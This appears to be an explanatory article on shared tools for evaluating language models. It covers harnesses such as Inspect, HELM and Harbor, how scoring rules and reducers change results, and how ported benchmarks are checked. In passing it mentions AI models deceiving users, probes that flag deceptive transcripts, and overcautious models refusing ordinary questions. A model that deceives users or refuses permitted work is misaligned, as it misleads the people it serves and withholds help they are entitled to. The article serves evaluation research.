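# Shared interfaces and standards for alignment evaluation tools

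## What a shared evaluation interface standardises

A language model takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word, part of a word or a single character). To produce whole sentences, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Evaluating a language model means giving it tasks and drawing conclusions from what it produces. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Alignment evaluations use the same methods to test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it deceives users or helps with requests it should refuse.

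Most evaluators use an evaluation harness rather than writing all the software for this themselves. A harness presents the test items to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. Well-known harnesses include the *LM Evaluation Harness* from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, HELM from Stanford University and *Inspect* from the UK AI Security Institute. A harness is one kind of shared interface, an agreed form for inputs and outputs that lets people swap or combine tools. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares what happens to a benchmark without a harness to a game of telephone. One group releases a test, other groups rewrite its code to suit their own models, and details are lost along the way. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments from the US standards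 agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Four kinds of signal

A signal is any number or label that evaluators treat as evidence about a model's behaviour or internal state. The most familiar signal is a test score, but reward models, judges and probes also produce signals. A reward model is trained on preferences between responses so that it can score any response, and developers use its scores to select outputs or train other models. A judge is a language model that evaluators prompt to grade or label another model's output. A probe is a small classifier run on activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input.

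| Signal | Input | Access to the tested model | Meaning of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Test items with reference answers or a marking rule | Its text output; under some rules, its token probabilities | Share of items correct under that rule |
| Reward model | A prompt and a response | Its text output | How far the response resembles those preferred in the training data |
| Judge | A prompt, a response and grading instructions | Its text output | The grade another model gives under those instructions |
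| Probe | Activations from one pass over a text | Its internals, which normally means its weights | How far the activations resemble those of the probe's positive training examples |

A test score, a reward, a judge's rating and a probe's output can all be 0.8, and a common file format can store them side by side, but the number means something different in each case. A test score of 0.8 means eight items right out of ten. A reward of 0.8 means nothing alone, because adding the same constant to every response's reward leaves every preference unchanged. The meaning of a judge's 0.8 depends on the wording of the grading instructions and on which model does the grading. A probe's 0.8 is a position on a scale set by its training examples, and someone still has to choose the threshold above which the probe raises a flag.

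### Layers of standardisation

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of a model m as a chain of functions:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here D is the dataset, P turns its items into prompts, I runs the model on them, E extracts and scores an answer from each output, and A combines the item scores into one number. Changing any step can change the score even if the model stays the same.

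Running a test covers D, P and I. Inspect, for instance, keeps datasets, solvers (the steps that put an item to the model) and scorers as separate parts. Settings that seem minor matter a good deal at this layer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 maths problems with different limits on answer length. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of eight new tokens, which cut off every response, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

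Scoring covers E and A, and it is difficult partly in principle. The same answer can be worded in many ways, and the best available tools for recognising that two wordings agree are the models under test. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Evaluators therefore restrict the possible answers, as in multiple choice, pay people to mark them, or let a model do the grading. The choice of scorer affects results even for maths problems with a single numerical answer. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same fixed set of outputs. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which matched equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

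Recording a result means saving the score, the model version, the settings and who ran the test. The agreed list of fields is called a schema, and *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for results from any harness. If the record includes the raw outputs, a later reader can also apply a different scorer without querying the model again.

Evaluations that read a model's internals need different agreements, covering which layer of the network to read, which token position, and how the activations are processed before a classifier receives them. They also need the model's weights, which the makers of most commercial models do not release. Limited access also affects scoring. Many companies sell their models through an API, an online service that returns text, and Biderman and colleagues note that many of these APIs withhold the token probabilities that standard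 benchmarks need.

A project can standardise one layer without standardising the others. If two laboratories save their results in the same schema but use different prompts, for example, their scores are still not comparable.

### Reproducible, comparable, valid

A result is reproducible if the same method and materials produce it again. Two scores are comparable if the difference between them reflects a difference in the thing measured. A measurement has construct validity if it captures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when construct validity is low.

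A shared harness helps most directly with reproducibility. Comparability is harder, because holding everything constant is not always fair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in its *Best Practice* (2026) that scoring criteria always be the same across models. Its guidance allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to learn the most each model can do, since a model's results on a prompt that suits it badly show little about its ability.

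A reproducible score can still be invalid. In one of the cybersecurity tasks that Berriche and colleagues audited, a model must name the root cause of a software vulnerability. The task's official scorer excludes answers it cannot parse from the total. Google's Gemma-4 gave only two parseable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, so it scored 100.0%. Rerunning the scorer on the saved outputs will give 100.0% again. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%, which is just as repeatable but hardly a better measure of Gemma-4's ability, since the model reached 70.9% with a common prompt format and a scorer that could parse its answers.

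The fault can also lie in the questions, which the harness cannot fix. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used web searches and a judge model to look for test items online, and flagged 47% of TruthfulQA, a benchmark meant to measure whether models avoid common falsehoods. A model trained on those items could do well by recall, and rerunning the test would reproduce its score exactly without revealing the problem.

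### True-positive and false-positive rates

Judges and probes often serve as detectors, for example by sorting transcripts into deceptive and honest ones. Accuracy alone describes a detector poorly when what it detects is rare. Balepur and colleagues tested how well several models spotted badly written exam questions in a set where few were flawed. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 87% of the time, while a rule that never flags anything would have agreed 93% of the time.

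A detector's true-positive rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-cases it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain deception, and a probe flags 40 of those 50 and 19 of the 950 honest ones. Its true-positive rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 2%. The never-flag rule has 0% for both, and is useless because it catches no deception. Lowering the probe's threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest transcripts, so a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

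How much a reader should trust a single flag depends on how common deceptive transcripts are, as well as on the two rates. In the invented example, 40 of 59 flags are correct, about two in three. If the rates stayed the same but only five transcripts in 1,000 were deceptive, the probe would raise about 24 flags, of which four would be correct.

### One exam, three scoring rules

The best-documented case of a harness changing a result dates from 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, built on EleutherAI's Harness. One of its tests was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam with four options per question in 57 subjects. Users noticed that LLaMA 65B, Meta's open model with 65 billion parameters, scored far below the figure in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*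 describes how the company looked for the cause by testing eight models with the three implementations of MMLU then in use: the original code from the Berkeley team behind the exam, HELM's and the Harness's. LLaMA 65B got 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the Harness.

The prompts differed slightly. The original code and HELM opened with a line naming the subject, while the Harness omitted that line and put the word "Choices" before the options. All three put five worked examples before each question. They differed more in how they turned the model's probabilities into an answer.

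The original code looks only at the probabilities of the four letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and counts the most probable letter as the answer. HELM lets the model generate its most probable next token, whatever that is, and checks it against the correct letter. The Harness, as of January 2023, computed the probability of each full answer, letter and text together. In the notation of Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, the score of answer a after prompt x is

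ℓ(a) = Σⱼ log P(aʲ | x, a^{<j})

that is, the sum over the answer's tokens of the log-probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Every extra token lowers this sum, so it tends to favour short answers. Evaluators can correct for that by dividing by the answer's length.

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, the correct answer is B. The model assigns a total probability of 0.60 to the four answer letters and 0.30 to "The", as the start of a sentence, and spreads the remaining 0.10 thinly over other tokens.

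| Option | Letter as next token | Answer text, given the letter | Full answer | Length in tokens | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 4 | −0.53 |
| B (correct) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 6 | −0.43 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 8 | −0.37 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 12 | −0.33 |

The same model, with the same probabilities, can be marked right or wrong on a question depending on the scoring method. If the method compares only the probabilities of the answer letters, the model picks B, which is correct. If the model has to generate a token, it produces "The", which matches no letter and scores nothing. If the method compares the probabilities of the full answers, the model picks A, which is wrong, and dividing by answer length changes its pick to D, which is also wrong.

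Six of Hugging Face's eight models show what this did to a leaderboard (scores in per cent):

| Model | Original: letters only | HELM: generated token | Harness, January 2023: full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

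Falcon 40B ranks first under the Harness and third under the other two. The full-answer rule lowered the strong models' scores by many points and raised some weak models' scores clearly above the 25% expected from guessing, so no fixed correction could convert the scores in one column into those in another. Those weak models probably gained because weak models have more trouble with the lettered format than with the questions. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX 20B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It scored 72.4% when the prompt did not list the options and the test compared the probabilities of the answer texts, but 26.5% in the lettered format. They concluded from its outputs that it was failing to follow the format. They add that if the lettered format had been the standard from the start, the field might well have dismissed the data used to train the model.

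Other details besides the scoring rule affected the results. With the same prompt, scoring the generated token can never give a higher score than comparing only the four letters, because whenever the right letter is the most probable token overall, it is also the most probable of the four. Yet Falcon 40B scored 1.3 points higher under HELM than under the original code, and Falcon 7B scored 2.4 points higher, so some other detail, perhaps the prompt wording, must have contributed. A fault in how that version of the Harness split text into tokens also put LLaMA models in particular at a disadvantage. The gap of about 15 points for LLaMA 65B is well established as an effect of the harness, but nobody has cleanly separated how much each cause contributed.

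Hugging Face declined to say which scoring rule is right. Comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters keeps the model from choosing anything else, which may inflate weaker models' scores, and closed models often do not expose those probabilities. Scoring a generated token tests both what the model knows and whether it follows the format, which could be what matters to someone building a product that has to return a letter.

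### After 2023

Volunteers working on the Harness rewrote its MMLU test to follow the original code and match its numbers, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard. For HELM's MMLU leaderboard, described in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) instead scored every model on the letter it generated, since APIs such as the one for Anthropic's Claude 3 returned no token probabilities. They ran all 57 subjects, up from five in earlier HELM leaderboards, and published every prompt and prediction. Their scores were within a point of the developers' own for most of the Llama models and 5.0 points lower for Claude 2.1. They could not keep the prompt identical for every model, because Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences and they had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter.

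So the two harnesses reconciled their numbers for LLaMA without settling on one rule. The *LM Evaluation Harness* now makes the choice visible, and its documentation lists published prompts, version numbers and named prompt formats that a user can switch when starting a run. To set the defaults, Biderman and colleagues follow the procedure that model developers agree on. If there is none, they follow a clear official implementation, and if that is also missing, common practice among evaluators. They defend this order as practical because developers are harder to persuade, and many do not let others run their models in the form they report. The order also gives the firms under evaluation a large say in how the evaluation works.

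The problem persists in newer models. Verma tested a model recorded as Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1% because it read the letter probabilities at the first position after a chat template (the wrapper that marks whose turn it is in a conversation), where the answer letter did not reliably appear. The comparable gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. On a cybersecurity benchmark, Berriche and colleagues found that the scoring method changed which of two models ranked higher. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% when scored from token probabilities, but they scored 45.7% and 85.9% respectively when scored from generated text.

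Agents are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Running them requires another layer of software, the scaffold, which supplies the tools and determines when the agent stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code.

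Agreeing on one set-up removes this variation from the published numbers, but the agreed set-up may still be a poor one. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models, identical except for their training text, under two defensible set-ups that differed in prompt format, scoring and averaging. The two set-ups ranked the models in largely reverse order, with a Kendall's τ of −0.6 (1 means the same order and −1 the exact opposite). A developer using these rankings to choose training data would have reached conflicting conclusions. Qian and colleagues also observe that the options in OLMES, an existing standard for multiple-choice tests, were chosen by convention and by the accuracy they yield, without a check of which gave the most informative signal.

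### Four questions for any shared interface

1. What does the interface fix? For MMLU in the Harness of January 2023, this was the prompt and the full-answer rule.
2. What does it leave free? Users of one harness can still run different versions of it, set different length limits or serve the model with different software.
3. What does it discard? A generated letter keeps no trace of whether the model gave that letter a probability of 0.9 or 0.3, and an average over 57 subjects hides a collapse in one of them.
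4. What evidence shows the effect? Berriche and colleagues distinguish scoring saved outputs a second time, which isolates the scorer exactly, from generating new outputs after a change further up the chain, where the effect includes everything the change did to the model's responses. Two published scores from different teams, with neither kind of test behind them, can reveal a discrepancy but seldom its cause.

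## How Inspect structures tasks, model runs and scoring

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, which makes evaluation software. According to UK AISI's guide, an evaluation in Inspect is a task that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Each test item, or sample, has an input for the model and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. The solver may call the model once or run an agent for many turns, and the scorer marks the answer against the target.

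### One question from prompt to accuracy

One of the guide's examples is a small set of questions about computer security. In one sample, the question is how to store passwords securely for an authentication system, and the target is "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt". The solver adds an instruction to act as a security expert and answer in a few words, then calls the model. Suppose the model replies, "Hash them with bcrypt and a unique salt."

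The scorer in this task is a judge that fills a template with the question, reply, target and grading instructions, sends it to a grader model and searches the response for a verdict such as "GRADE: C" (correct). It stores the C in a Score object. A reducer converts the C to 1.0, and the accuracy metric averages this with the other samples' values. Inspect writes a log with the settings, each sample's output and score, and the final metrics.

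A Score has one essential field, the value, which is usually a letter or a number. Optional fields hold the answer that the scorer extracted, an explanation, a reason code for abnormal results and any other metadata. The code in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* includes a text matcher, a judge and a home-made scorer, and all of them return this same object. On the password question they could easily disagree:

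| Scorer | What it checks | Value for the bcrypt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Text matcher, `includes()` | Whether the whole target appears in the reply | I (incorrect) |
| Judge, `model_graded_fact()` | Whether a grader model finds the target's content in the reply | C, if the grader accepts bcrypt alone |
| Custom scorer | Whether "Argon2" or "bcrypt" appears in the reply | C |

The text matcher fails a good answer because its wording differs from the target. The custom scorer passes that answer, but would also pass "Never use bcrypt". All three scorers return a Score, so an evaluator can replace one with another without changing the rest of the task, or load human ratings from a file as Scores. The resulting accuracies look alike, so a reader has to check the scorer's name in the log to learn what kind of test produced them.

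Inspect's default grader makes model-graded scores harder to compare between models. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* reference documentation, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user assigns another grader. Two models that run the same task on default settings therefore have different graders, and the difference between their scores reflects both how well each model answers and how it grades.

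### How grades become numbers

Inspect's standard scorers use four letters, which a function named `value_to_float()` converts:

| Letter | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| C | Correct | 1.0 |
| P | Partially correct | 0.5 |
| I | Incorrect | 0.0 |
| N | No answer | 0.0 |

The function also accepts numbers, numbers written as text, and common pairs such as "yes" and "no". Any other text becomes 0.0. If a scorer returns "pass" for every sample, Inspect reports an accuracy of zero unless the scorer's author also supplies a conversion rule for the reducer. The 0.5 for partial credit is also a convention, and it means that ten half-right answers produce the same accuracy as five right and five wrong ones.

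The two zeros matter more for alignment work. Suppose a scorer checks for refusals before it checks the answer, and two models fail the password question. One replies, "Encrypt them with AES", which is wrong because the target specifies hashing. The other replies, "I can't help with that."

| Stage | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's value | I | N |
| Scorer's reason code | None | `refusal` |
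| After the default reducer | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Original score in the full log | I, beside the model's text | N and `refusal`, beside the model's text |

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. On the remaining 20, one gives bad security advice and the other is overcautious, but both have an accuracy of 0.80. Inspect's default reducer takes a mean, so it converts letter scores to numbers even when each question runs only once, and the accuracy metric never receives the N ("no answer").

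Some parts of the log show more of this difference than others. The complete sample records contain the model's text and the original score with its reason. UK AISI's *Log Files* also describes quicker ways to read a large log. The sample summaries keep each score's value but drop the reason, and the header has only settings and aggregate results, so it shows 0.80 for both models. An evaluator can add the `frequency()` metric to show the difference in the results. It counts letters before the reducer runs and would report 20% I for one model and 20% N for the other.

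That works only if the scorer detects the refusal. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, `includes()`, `match()` and `exact()` return I for any text that does not match, so a refusal gets an I and no reason code. The default judge can return only C or I, plus P if the user allows partial credit. In these cases, the refusal is recorded only in the model's saved text.

### Samples without a verdict

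When a judge returns text with no readable grade, Inspect marks the sample as unscored, using the special value NaN ("not a number"), and leaves it out of the average. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one correct, one incorrect, one on which the scorer crashed and one with an unreadable verdict. If the user has set the run to continue after errors, the accuracy is 1/2.

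The policy treats a failure differently depending on whether the tested model or the grader produced the faulty output. If the tested model ignores the required answer format, the extraction scorers mark the sample incorrect and it still counts toward the total. If the grader fails, the sample is excluded. This rule would have prevented Gemma-4's score of 100% on the cybersecurity task.

Leaving out the grader's failures is fair to the tested model as long as they are unrelated to the quality of the answers. If a judge marks 60 of 100 responses correct and 20 incorrect, and fails on the rest, Inspect reports 75% accuracy, but the accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Inspect also reports the number of unscored samples, so a reader could see the problem here, but it counts them after combining repeated runs. A sample with one correct run and one unreadable verdict therefore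 scores 1.0 and isn't counted as unscored.

### Repeated runs

Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, so Inspect can put each sample to the model several times. Each repetition is an epoch, and the reducer combines a sample's epochs into one value. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists nine built-in reducers. Five of them show how far apart the results can be for a question that a model answered correctly in three of five attempts:

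| Reducer | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `mean` | Average of all attempts | 0.6 |
| `mode` | Most common outcome | 1.0 |
| `at_least_4` | 1 if at least four attempts succeed | 0.0 |
| `pass_at_2` | Chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds | 0.9 |
| `pass_k_2` | Chance that both of two attempts succeed | 0.3 |

With c successes in n attempts, the last two rows follow from counting the ways to draw k attempts:

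pass_at_k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass_k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the ten possible pairs, one contains two failures and three contain two successes, so the score is 0.9 if at least one output must succeed and 0.3 if both must. The 0.9 is useful to someone who can try twice and recognise a good answer, and the 0.3 to someone who needs the model to work every time. Both are valid summaries of the same five outputs, so a published score should include the name of the reducer.

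When Inspect reduces the scores from several epochs to one, the combined score keeps an answer or explanation only if it was identical in every epoch, and it can lose reason codes that differ between epochs. The log still contains the individual epoch scores.

### Porting existing benchmarks

UK AISI founded Inspect Evals, a companion library of benchmarks that contributors have rewritten to run in Inspect, with London-based Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining the library, which then held just over 70 evaluations. Volunteer engineers did much of the rewriting in groups of five to ten that worked for five weeks under one project manager.

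To check a port, contributors run a frontier model on it and confirm that the score is within 5% of the published one. UK AISI's *Technical Contribution Guide* therefore normally requires a benchmark to have a published result for at least one frontier model. This check is weaker than a parity experiment, which runs the same model on both the original and the converted version, because a published score may come from settings nobody can reconstruct. Abbas and colleagues found deviations fairly common, since benchmark authors often leave out details such as the temperature (how randomly the model picks its tokens) or the exact API endpoint. Some reference implementations also had bugs, so a port that copies them reproduces the wrong score, and a correct port fails the check until somebody finds out why.

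Contributors should run the check on the whole dataset when they can, but because of cost they often use a random subset that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the items. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that sampling adds noise and can miss rare cases.

Sampling noise on a small subset is large compared with the 5% tolerance. For a model that would score 70% on both versions, the standard error on 100 random questions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the tolerance is also in percentage points, a flawless port would miss the reference score by more than five points roughly a quarter of the time, and a port with a fault that lowers the score by five points would pass about half the time. Reducing the failure rate of a flawless port to one in twenty would take about 320 questions. Passing the check on a small subset is therefore good evidence that a port has no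 large faults, but shows little about small ones.

Agent tasks are even harder to check, because there are few of them and a model may complete none. Contributors then have to read the logs by hand to make sure that a broken tool or another fixable fault did not cause the failures.

### Comparing two models

Abbas and colleagues object to leaderboards that rank models by average score without any error estimate. They use two methods to judge whether a difference between models A and B is more than noise. The unpaired method treats the two sets of results as independent and combines their standard errors:

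SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The paired method takes the difference between the two models' scores on each question, and divides the standard deviation of those differences, SD_d, by the square root of the number of questions, N:

SE_paired = SD_d / √N

In both cases the 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose two models answer the same 400 questions, with these invented results:

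| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 260 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 80 |

Model A scores 75% and model B scores 70%. The unpaired standard error is 3.2 points, so the interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to 11.2 points and includes zero. The paired standard error is 1.9 points, and the interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8. The paired method is more precise because both models got the same result on 340 of the questions, and the difficulty of those questions no longer adds noise to the comparison.

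The paired calculation requires both models' results on every question, which is a strong practical reason for a shared log that records individual samples. But neither formula accounts for scorer errors, and an error that lowers one model's score more than the other's can produce a narrow interval around the wrong difference.

For repeated runs, Abbas and colleagues adopt a rule from the statistician Evan Miller of Anthropic. They run 100 random samples ten times each and look for the number of repetitions K at which

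E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

The left side is the average variance between attempts at the same question, divided by K. The right side is the variance between the questions' average scores. If those variances were 0.09 and 0.16, five repetitions would reduce the left side to 0.018. More repetitions would then help little, so the evaluator would do better to add questions.

### The collection and its users

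UK AISI's guide lists over 200 ready-made evaluations as of November 2026. The catalogue in UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* had 109 entries in June, in 12 categories including safeguards, scheming and cybersecurity. The two figures probably cover different things, since one entry can hold several tasks, and a separate register now lets people list evaluations they host elsewhere. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, has taken over maintenance, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

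Several organisations that test frontier models have replaced their in-house frameworks with Inspect, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models. Apollo wrote in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that moving evaluations into its partners' frameworks had been "quite painful", and that it hoped the field would settle on Inspect as the default for sharing them. UK AISI lists tools that others have built on Inspect, such as Anthropic's Petri, which tests hypotheses about alignment. Transluce, a research lab, provides a converter that loads Inspect logs into its transcript viewer. The converter puts the scores into a uniform format and saves the raw score data with them.

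METR, a non-profit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, also began moving to Inspect. It had its own format for agent tasks, the METR Task Standard, and its own software for running them, *Vivaria*. In an undated notice on the Vivaria website, METR announced that it was switching its internal tools to Inspect and recommended Inspect for new projects, but it did not withdraw the Task Standard. METR's newer platform, *Hawk*, runs Inspect evaluations in the cloud. The two formats use the word "task" differently. According to METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024), a task under the Task Standard corresponds roughly to one Inspect sample, and an Inspect task to what METR called a task family. Task counts from before and after the move therefore cannot be compared directly.

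### One error, many users

Abbas and colleagues warn that a widely used central repository can become a single point of failure, because a fault in one implementation spreads to everyone who runs it. They also fear a monoculture in which the field neglects abilities that the shared collection does not cover. The counterargument is that shared code has more readers, who find faults that would survive for years in one laboratory's private scripts. Apollo Research gave a related reason for switching to Inspect, which is that pooled effort produces one robust implementation instead of several separate ones.

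Inspect's history shows both benefits and risks of sharing code. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) includes a fix, dated 6 October, to the `exact()` and `f1()` scorers, which had awarded a perfect score whenever normalisation, the clean-up of text before comparison, left the target empty. Any task with such a target inherited the fault from the shared code, but a single fix reached every user who updated. Updates can also change scores that were not wrong. Three days later, UK AISI changed how some prompts order text and images, and warned that baselines might shift on a rerun. Someone comparing results across versions can therefore mistake a software change for a change in the model.

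Inspect Evals now accepts code changes only from contributors its maintainers have already approved, and asks everyone else to report problems and upload logs that demonstrate them. Anyone can still read the code, and a log is good evidence of a scoring fault. Abbas and colleagues do not count how many faults users caught or missed, so the size of the benefit from extra readers is unknown.

Having more people read the code probably helps most when results look wrong, such as a perfect score for a nonsensical answer. A believable score that is ten points too low gives nobody a reason to check the code. If Meta had also used the Harness for its MMLU figure in 2023, the two scores for LLaMA 65B would have agreed and users would have noticed nothing. The warning is stronger than the reply for errors of this kind. The best protection against them is a second, independently written implementation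 of the most influential benchmarks.

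## How Harbor converts agent benchmarks to one format

Harbor is an open-source Python library that grew out of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. It converts each benchmark with code called an adapter. Harbor requires a parity experiment, in which contributors run the same agent on the original benchmark and the converted one. Inspect Evals, by contrast, usually accepts a port that scores within 5% of a published result. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) describes more than 80 adapters and a large study that used them.

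### Four parts of a task

Every Harbor task has an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. The environment is a container, an isolated system with the files and programs the task needs. After the agent has worked in it, a test script writes a number, normally between 0 and 1, to a reward file. The solution is a script that completes the task correctly. A bug-fixing exercise and a multiple-choice exam both fit this form:

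| Part | HumanEvalFix (faulty Python functions) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Repair the function | Answer the question and write the letter to a file |
| Environment | Container with the faulty code | Container with a place for the answer file |
| Tests | Run the benchmark's unit tests on the repaired code | Compare the letter with the correct one |
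| Solution | The repaired function | The correct letter |

In Harbor, an agent is a scaffold, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, that can run with different models. Without a common format, connecting n agents to m benchmarks takes about m × n pieces of code, one for each pair. Harbor reduces this to m + n, because each benchmark needs one adapter and each agent needs one connection. In May 2026, Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Connecting 22 agents to 80 benchmarks this way takes 102 pieces of code instead of about 1,760.

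Harbor saves much more work in writing the code than in checking it. Something can still go wrong in any of the 1,760 combinations, and a parity experiment usually covers one or two per benchmark. Harbor's users therefore have to assume that an adapter that works with one agent also works with the others.

The single reward also represents very different quantities. StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, gives 1 for a safe refusal. AlgoTune asks agents to speed up programs, and its adapter turns a speed-up of x into log(x) / (log(x) + 1), so a program that runs twice as fast earns about 0.41 with natural logarithms. SLDBench is a set of problems about predicting how models improve with scale. Shi and colleagues rescale its rewards, which can be negative, so that a raw reward of zero becomes 0.5.

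### From reference solution to review

A contributor writes code, called an adapter, that turns each original item into a Harbor task, and then runs every reference solution, which should earn full marks. When one fails, the fault may be in the adapter or in the original benchmark. SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, had 15 invalid reference solutions, and another nine tasks ran out of time. The scoring script of DA-Code, a data-analysis benchmark, needed 11 corrections before the benchmark's own answers passed. Such repairs make a test fairer but can also make new scores differ from those published before the repair.

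This check shows that the tests accept one correct answer. They could still reject other correct answers or accept wrong ones.

The contributor and Harbor's team then agree on an agent, a model and a number of runs. If the original benchmark works with an agent that Harbor supports, both versions of the benchmark use that agent. If the benchmark has its own agent, the contributor ports it to Harbor. Many benchmarks have no agent because they put questions directly to a model. In that case, the contributor copies the original code and adds an agent to the copy. This applies to 34 of the 60 benchmarks in Shi and colleagues' parity tables. A match on one of these shows that Harbor's results agree with those of the modified copy, but the benchmark's published scores may still differ.

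Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)*, written for AI agents that build adapters, requires identical versions, prompts, tools and time limits for the original benchmark and its Harbor adaptation. Contributors try five to ten tasks on each, then do one full run on each before increasing to three full runs. Harbor's *Adapters (Human Guide)* allows a representative subset when the full benchmark costs too much. For CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, the subset was 10 of 1,507 tasks.

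Every adapter then goes through three stages of review. A bot checks the code, the format and the reference solution run. One to three trained reviewers check the conversion, the environment and the parity results, and the team lead gives final approval.

### The parity results

The tables give a pair of scores for 59 benchmarks, and in 56 of them the two averages are within two points of each other. The exceptions are FrontierCS (coding problems), PIXIU (financial language tasks) and USACO (problems from the USA Computing Olympiad). Each score is a mean with its standard error across runs. The unpaired formula for comparing two models also gives an approximate interval for the difference between two versions of a benchmark. For a 90% interval with three runs on each side, the multiplier is about 2.13. The intervals are wide for the three worst matches and narrow for Reasoning Gym, a set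 of generated logic and maths puzzles:

| Benchmark | Tasks run / total | Original (%) | Harbor (%) | Difference (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCS | 10 / 172 | 68.9 ± 11.5 | 53.4 ± 9.9 | −15.5 | −48 to 17 |
| PIXIU | 435 / 54,083 | 90.1 ± 3.3 | 85.2 ± 6.4 | −4.9 | −22 to 12 |
| USACO | 304 / 304 | 40.3 ± 0.4 | 43.0 ± 1.4 | +2.7 | −1.2 to 6.6 |
| Reasoning Gym | 576 / 576 | 85.7 ± 0.4 | 85.9 ± 0.3 | +0.2 | −0.9 to 1.3 |

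All four intervals include zero, so none of these differences is statistically significant. But the FrontierCS data are also compatible with an adapter that lowers the agent's score by 40 points, and the lack of a significant difference there is mostly due to the small amount of data.

An equivalence test assumes the versions differ unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator sets the largest acceptable difference in advance, and declares the versions equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. With a margin of five points, Reasoning Gym passes and the other three remain undecided. This result applies only to the agent, model and tasks in the experiment. The intervals account for variation between runs, but not for the choice of ten FrontierCS tasks out of 172.

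Harbor uses a simpler rule, under which two versions match if their ranges of run scores overlap. In symbols, for sides A and B:

max(A) ≥ min(B) and max(B) ≥ min(A)

With three runs per side, a perfect adapter fails this rule one time in ten. Six different scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 equally likely ways, and in two of them every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. More runs make the rule more lenient because they widen the ranges. If scores follow a normal distribution and a fault shifts the average by two standard deviations of a single run, three runs per side would expose the fault about 62% of the time, but ten would expose it only about 9% of the time. In an equivalence test, by contrast, extra runs narrow the interval and make a real fault easier to detect.

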